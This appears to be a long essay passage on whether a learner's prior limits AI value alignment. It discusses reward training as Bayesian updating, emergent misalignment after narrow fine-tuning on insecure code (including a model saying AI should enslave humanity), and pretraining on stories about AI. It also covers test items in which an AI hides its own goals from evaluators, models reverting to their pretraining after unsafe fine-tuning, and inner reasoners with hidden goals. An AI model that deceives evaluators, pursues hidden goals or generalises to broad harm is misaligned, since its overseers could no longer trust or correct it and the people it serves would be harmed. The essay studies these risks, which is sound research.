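*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post from 2026, offers the objector a different kind of support. It argues that people's values are learnable because human motivation passes through a small number of channels in the brain, where small genetic changes could alter behaviour. A machine has far less to learn if ten numbers capture most of what motivates a person than if it takes a thousand. People's inconsistency would then be encouraging, since it could result from the detail lost when many concerns are compressed into a few signals.

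The post relies on a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng derived for learning from an expert's behaviour. Suppose k features determine how good an outcome is, γ is the discount factor, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. A machine can then match the expert if the number m of demonstrations is at least

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 120 million demonstrations for ten features and 21 billion for a thousand. The post concludes that alignment might be feasible with ten features but would be hopeless with a thousand.

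The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, but a machine might need far fewer, so the figure of 21 billion doesn't prove that complex values are out of reach. The formula also assumes that the designers already know which features matter and that the expert is worth imitating. It guarantees that the machine will do about as well as the expert, but not that the machine has learned what the expert wants. For example, whether the person in the canteen has ten channels or a thousand, "likes salad, chooses perversely" would still fit every lunch.

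One commenter pointed out that an AI model might use a single direction in its internal activity for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number is useful only to a mind that already has the concept. The commenter also doubted that simple rewards imply simple values, because what a brain learns also depends on a lifetime of enormously detailed experience. The post's author replied that having few channels still limits how complicated values can be, but acknowledged that a machine with different channels might not arrive at values compatible with ours.

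Researchers can test this proposal. If there are about ten important dimensions, a model that learns from people's choices between pairs of options should improve quickly and level off after roughly 150 comparisons. That result would show that a model can predict people's values from few comparisons within the range of the questions. It would not show what happens outside that range, which was the harder part of the problem for Skalse and Abate.

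### Communities that disagree and people who change their minds

Values vary between communities and change over time, but this doesn't prove that data can override the prior, because the prior may permit many different values. Babies in Budapest learn Hungarian and babies in Seoul learn Korean, and nobody thinks the Korean babies first had to overcome a bias towards Hungarian. Their prior permitted both languages, and experience determined which one they learned. Moral variation could instead involve a real innate leaning that some communities teach their children to overcome.

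We can't tell which is right from the adults' final values, but we might be able to from the speed of learning. If people accept a narrow rule after one example but need much more evidence to accept a wide one, they had a leaning towards the narrow rule and the evidence overcame it. The experiments on rules suggest such a leaning, though they don't show where it came from. The leaning may also matter outside the laboratory, because Nichols treats rules that protect only one's own group as narrow. According to May, Nichols thinks different evidence could move people towards more inclusive rules, such as extending the vote to women.

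The human prior permits some terrible results. The townspeople who drove burning cats and dogs at their besiegers in about 1645 had the same innate prior as people today, who find the idea revolting. Children in that town who learned to laugh at it had successfully acquired their community's values. The objector's claim that most children succeed is therefore true only if success means agreement with the community. Designers who want a machine to have *good* values need a standard beyond that agreement, and children's success rate doesn't provide one.

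Consensus can even hide the problem. Nichols argues that learners treat disagreement as a sign that a statement is true only relative to some standard. An Australian child who thinks of July as a winter month may learn from films that it is summer elsewhere. Likewise, a child who finds that people disagree about marrying cousins may conclude that the rule depends on where one lives. Nearly everyone condemns stealing, so that rule seems universal. This is sensible reasoning, but a child in a town where everyone approves of a cruelty would conclude by the same reasoning that it is universally acceptable.

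Moral change is a better example for the objector, because people sometimes depart from what their community taught them. May discusses the rapid shift in Americans' attitudes towards gay people. Polls suggest that it happened across many age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, whereas it would have come mainly from younger generations if children had simply learned new rules from their parents. May thinks a larger cause was that people learned that someone they already loved or respected, such as a daughter, friend or colleague, was gay. They could not easily accept that person's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the conflict by accepting all such relationships.

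Nobody had to program this correction, which came from people learning an ordinary fact about someone they knew. Social influence probably helped too, since people take moral cues from those they trust. But the fact could change a father's mind only because he already loved his daughter and that love outweighed the rule. A father who gave the rule more weight could restore consistency by rejecting her. A machine that had learned the rule but had no attachment to anyone could learn the same fact about the daughter without having any conflict to resolve.

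## What trained language models show about priors and values

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a network until it predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. The text includes many stories by parents who have loved a daughter, which the model has never done. In post-training, developers adjust the network further with a much smaller set of example answers and ratings, so that it responds as a helpful assistant should. If the prior limits what a value learner can become, the limit should appear in what post-training fails to change.

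### In what sense pretraining is a prior

A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After "The neighbour's cat got into the kitchen, so I", it might assign a thousand times as much probability to the narrator carrying the cat home as to the narrator hurting it. Post-training starts from these probabilities, so they act as a prior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) defines a model's "alignment prior" more narrowly, as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a certain character, such as an AI assistant.

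Unlike the canteen learner's prior, a pretrained language model's prior came from data, so developers who dislike it can pretrain again on different text. It also assigns probability to answers rather than to hypotheses about what people want. Two models could give the same answers today and still change differently under the same further training, because the effect of that training depends on each network's internal workings and on the training method's inductive bias.

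### Reward training as an update

In reward training, a scoring program rates the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a model that pursues the score alone may end up producing strange text that the scoring program happens to like. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best compromise between score and penalty is

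new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this kind of training approximates a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The match is imperfect because a reward is a score that somebody chose and need not be a probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the exponential reward term a "pseudo-likelihood".

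Suppose a student asks a model about a weak essay. Answer A points out the main flaw and answer B praises the essay. Before training, the model gives A with 1% probability and B with 99%. If A's reward is higher by 5β, training multiplies A's weight relative to B's by e⁵, or about 148. The weights are then 1.48 for A and 0.99 for B, so A's probability is about 60%.

| Starting probability of A | Reward advantage of A | New probability of A |
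|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5β | 60% |
| 1% | 10β | 99.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 5β | about 1 in 7 million |
| 0% | any | 0% |
| 1% | none | 1% |

The first two rows support the objector, because a moderate reward corrected a prior that was badly wrong about which answer to give. Developers also choose β. Halving it doubles the advantage measured in units of β, which moves A from the first row to the second.

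An answer that starts at 0% stays there. Language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the third row matters more in practice. An answer that starts at one in a billion needs a score advantage of about 21β to become as likely as the competing answer. It may never be scored at all, because the scoring program rates only answers that the model produces, and the model will almost never produce this one. If developers know what the answer is, they can avoid this problem by first training the model on written examples of it.

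In the last row the rewards are equal, so the odds do not change, just as ten thousand lunches left the canteen learner's weights unchanged. This happens whenever two answers get the same score, for instance because raters overlook a security flaw in one of two programs. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the trained model as the original one updated to account for the reward, so equal rewards leave the odds between the two answers as they were.

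The formula describes the ideal result for each question separately. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so training it on questions about essays can also change its answers about medicine.

### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already gone through post-training, to write computer code with security flaws. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model answered that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, according to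 Nature Asia's press summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026.

All the training examples were about code, so by the size principle they should favour a narrow rule about code over a general rule of doing harm. But the retrained model generalised beyond code on about a fifth of the questions.

This may be partly because the wide generalisation is easier for a network to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and others in which general misalignment was more stable than narrow misalignment and training reached it more efficiently. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying how fast a model learned at each stage of training, but no schedule made the model behave much better on other questions while doing equally well on the training examples.

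*You Are What You Eat* gives a formula that shows how a preference for easy solutions can work against alignment. Suppose a simple solution U is misaligned and a complicated solution V is aligned. For an ideal Bayesian learner with n examples, roughly,

log odds of U to V = (λ_V − λ_U) × ln n − (ℓ_U − ℓ_V) × n,

where ℓ is a solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. If V is more complex by 10 and U's error is larger by 0.001, U stays ahead until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples. After that, accuracy wins.

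If U and V fit the examples equally well, the last term disappears and each new example makes the learner more confident in U. The canteen learner's odds didn't change because each of its accounts was a single fixed hypothesis. In a network, many settings implement each solution, and as examples accumulate, the complicated solution loses a larger share of its settings than the simple one. More data can therefore strengthen a wrong conclusion that no example contradicts. The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, and researchers don't yet know how closely ordinary training follows it.

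Where misalignment spreads can be partly predicted before harmful training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts in the starting model's internal activity. After the training, nearer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before the training. An AI model judged the harm, and its scores correlated at only about 0.60 with human ratings, so the finding is more reliable for groups of prompts than for single answers.

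Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They reject the popular explanation that the training gives a model an evil persona. When they told a model to play an evil character, the harm in its answers did not depend on the distance from any training data.

Someone who thinks the argument is trivially true of all learning can cite this result as support. If the spread depends on which prompts the starting model treats as similar, it is the same kind of generalisation that lets a network recognise a new breed of dog. But in that case the starting model, as well as the examples, determined which answers would go wrong.

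Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the starting model from that of later training. The starting model's internal activity on each question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. Training on bad financial advice and training on insecure code did not make answers to the same questions harmful to the same degree, so the starting model did not determine everything.

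In one experiment, researchers trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted answers did too, though less. One possible explanation is that any narrow training partly overwrites the good behaviour a model learned in post-training and lets older patterns from pretraining return.

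The percentages in this research are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they depend on a small set of questions, the judge, and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. A model that has only become less capable can also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models after training on thirteen datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. But the basic effect has now appeared in too many models and datasets to be an accident of one test.

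Li and colleagues say that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. The bad answers were easy to recognise, but finding them required asking a model trained on code a question about philosophy.

### Changing what models read about AI

Tice and colleagues changed the prior itself. They pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable settings, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text without the documents that mentioned AI, which made up about 9% of it. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus extra documents. The third model's were artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly, and the fourth's were about AI systems that face temptation and behave well. The added documents included news articles, science fiction and textbook chapters, and made up about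 1% of the total.

Each model then answered thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from the evaluators. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option before any post-training.

| Text used in pretraining | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions kept out of the documents |
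|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may partly reflect confusion rather than a settled leaning towards misbehaviour. The drop to 9% is harder to dismiss, though it could come from training aimed at those particular questions, since Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents on good behaviour for each question in the first column. The results in the second column remove most of that concern, although the same AI model wrote both sets of questions.

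The effect persisted after post-training. All four models were trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, so adding examples about deception and power might have narrowed the gap.

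Such a head start could roughly halve the reward advantage the aligned option needs to bring the misaligned option down to 1%. Under the reward formula, that advantage is about 4.4β if the misaligned option starts at 45% and about 2.3β if it starts at 9%.

Other results fit less neatly. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read descriptions of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They also found that stories about well-behaved AI in pretraining don't protect a model from emergent misalignment. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones, they tested single answers rather than behaviour in real tasks, and the cost of pretraining kept them from repeating the runs.

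The experiment by Tice and colleagues is still the best evidence that developers can change this kind of prior with data. A defender of the ceiling argument will add that someone had to decide which of the two options was aligned. Most people would agree on the aligned option when the question is about a successor that deceives its evaluators, but Tice and colleagues leave open which values developers should aim for in general.

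### Whether models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that post-training is shallower than it looks. In their theory, a model is like a row of springs, one for each dataset it has learned, and a larger dataset makes a stiffer spring. Further training stretches the weak springs most. If pretraining used a thousand times as much text as alignment, a small disturbance would damage what the model learned in alignment about a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. They derive this by treating the model as a program that compresses its data and assuming a particular pattern in how often different texts occur. They name that assumption as the derivation's main weakness.

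In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned pretrained models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers produced the lower training error in all 27 comparisons. The errors were 0.159 and 0.202 in one comparison, and 0.1719 and 0.1721 in the closest. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the earlier copies' answers could be easier to predict.

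In a second, more telling experiment, the researchers trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers began with the best scores, but their scores then fell fastest. The decline slowed as the models' behaviour approached that of the pretrained model. The early decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

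Ji and colleagues found the same rebound when they trained models to write cheerful film reviews and then gloomy ones. This supports the objector, because a tendency that affects film reviews as much as safety is not specific to values.

Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of late training can achieve a lot, though the theory might suggest otherwise. They trained one model on stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of pretraining, where the stories made up about a thousandth of all the text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. This is compatible with the result from Ji and colleagues, who trained their models towards the opposite behaviour. The post-training in Tice and colleagues' study did not do that, so the effects of good late training may last only until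 someone trains against them.

### Cheap to select, hard to check

Optimists can argue that a prior built from human text is already close to human values. People have written a lot about kindness, promises and fair shares, so a pretrained model already gives the answers people want with reasonable probability, and a modest reward is enough to make those answers more likely. A machine that began with random behaviour would have to produce them by chance before reward could reinforce them. Pretraining may also give a model a usable copy of many of the assumptions that help a grandmother understand a toddler.

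This is a strong point against versions of the ceiling argument in which the learner has no human background. But a prior can be close to human values only in that it makes them likely, and human text makes other things likely too. The letter about driving burning cats at the enemy is human text, and a model that predicts text well should be able to continue it in the same cheerful tone. Something has to favour the values over the cruelties, and rewards do this where people can grade the answers. Otherwise, the result depends on how common each is in the text and on what the network learns easily.

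Defenders of the ceiling argument worry about those ungraded questions, because the prior largely shapes the answers and a failure may go unseen when nobody has a better answer to compare it with. Optimists can reply that developers can change the training text, as Tice and colleagues did. That works when developers know in which direction to change it. For questions that people can judge, then, a language model's prior looks like an ordinary starting point that data can correct. The dispute is about how many important questions people can't judge, and no experiment has measured that yet.

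### The alchemist and the chemist

A prior can also differ from a human one in what it treats as similar. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but they group them differently, so the alchemist would probably draw the wrong lesson from the chemist's examples.

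To make this exact, they describe a teacher, Alice, who tells a student, Bob, about a new object only by comparisons, such as whether it is more like a cat than like a chair. Suppose Bob's own sense of similarity disagrees with Alice's on a fraction ε of comparisons. The number he needs then grows in proportion to

1 / (1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)).

If they disagree on 10% of comparisons, Bob needs about 1.9 times as many as a student who always agrees with Alice. At 40% he needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough. At 90% he again needs about 1.9 times as many, provided he knows to reverse everything Alice tells him. Unlike the canteen learner, he can find this out by comparing his judgments with Alice's on objects they both know.

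Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with over 425,000 human judgements of similarity. As their theory predicted, the models most and least like people learned new categories from a few pictures better than the models in between. They conclude that human-like representations are often enough for learning from little data, but not necessary.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tried the same idea on moral judgements instead of pictures, whose labels don't depend on the learner's point of view. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was. They gave a simple learning program a fixed table, taken from a language model, of how similar the actions were to one another. The program learned from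 feedback on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

The closer the table was to people's sense of similarity, the better the program chose and the fewer bad actions it tried while learning. For example, a program that loses points for stealing sweets should avoid other thefts before it has tried them. The pattern held for other values, including honesty and fairness. But for how difficult an action is, human-like tables did not significantly improve the choices among new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person.

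They infer that in more complex settings there will be "an upper bound on value alignment" for a learner with the wrong representations. This is close to the ceiling argument, but they had fixed the learner's similarity table in advance, so no feedback could change it. Training a real language model changes which things it treats as similar. Their control experiment also supports the objection. When the program had to learn the length of each description instead of its morality, a human-like table was no longer the best one, which fits the general rule that a bias must suit its task.

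### Whether a non-human prior is a safety problem

If priors unlike ours only slow learning down, they are a problem for engineers and not especially for alignment, a doubt Christiano himself has raised. He thinks training a neural network amounts to using the wrong prior, which makes networks need a lot of data and generalise in ways people would not endorse. But if neural networks are the method that works, designers of both safe and unsafe systems will use them, and it isn't clear that this shared handicap puts the safe systems at a disadvantage.

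He still concludes that it is an alignment problem, because a network's prior favours models that predict what people can check, such as whether a customer clicked "satisfied", but people care about things that are harder to check, such as whether she really was satisfied. He also argues that getting a system to act on these things takes extra work, so systems that pursue what people can check could have a competitive advantage.

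Christiano's other reason is that a network may make up for its prior by learning an inner reasoner that uses a better one. In theory, a broad enough prior P can never be too wrong. For any computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for all data x, so with enough data P predicts about as well as Q. With limited data, learning such a reasoner and using its predictions may be the easiest way to predict well. Christiano expects the reasoner to pursue goals, and training might fail to reveal that those goals are wrong, as with the pi-calculator. He considers this a serious obstacle in theory and is unsure how much it will matter in practice.

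His preferred remedy is to give the system a better prior at the start, so that no inner reasoner could improve on it. The system would look for a written note Z, containing background facts and rules of thumb, that maximises

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

People judge how plausible the note is, which gives the first term. For each case xᵢ in the data, they then judge how probable the actual outcome yᵢ would be if the note were true. Nobody has to read all the data, because each judgement concerns one note or one case. Suppose people find note A ten times as plausible as note B, but B makes each of five outcomes twice as probable as A does. Together the five cases favour B by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, so B ends up 3.2 times as probable as A. The data have corrected people's first impression, and every judgement involved came from people. The system then predicts new cases as people would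 if they accepted note B.

A note short enough for one person to read would give only human-level predictions. For longer notes, Christiano would have AI systems help people make the judgements. A network that learned to imitate those judgements could still generalise in its own way.

Pretraining on human text gives a language model much of the background knowledge that such notes would contain. But the model stores its assumptions in billions of numerical settings, so people can't read and reject a bad one as they could in a note.
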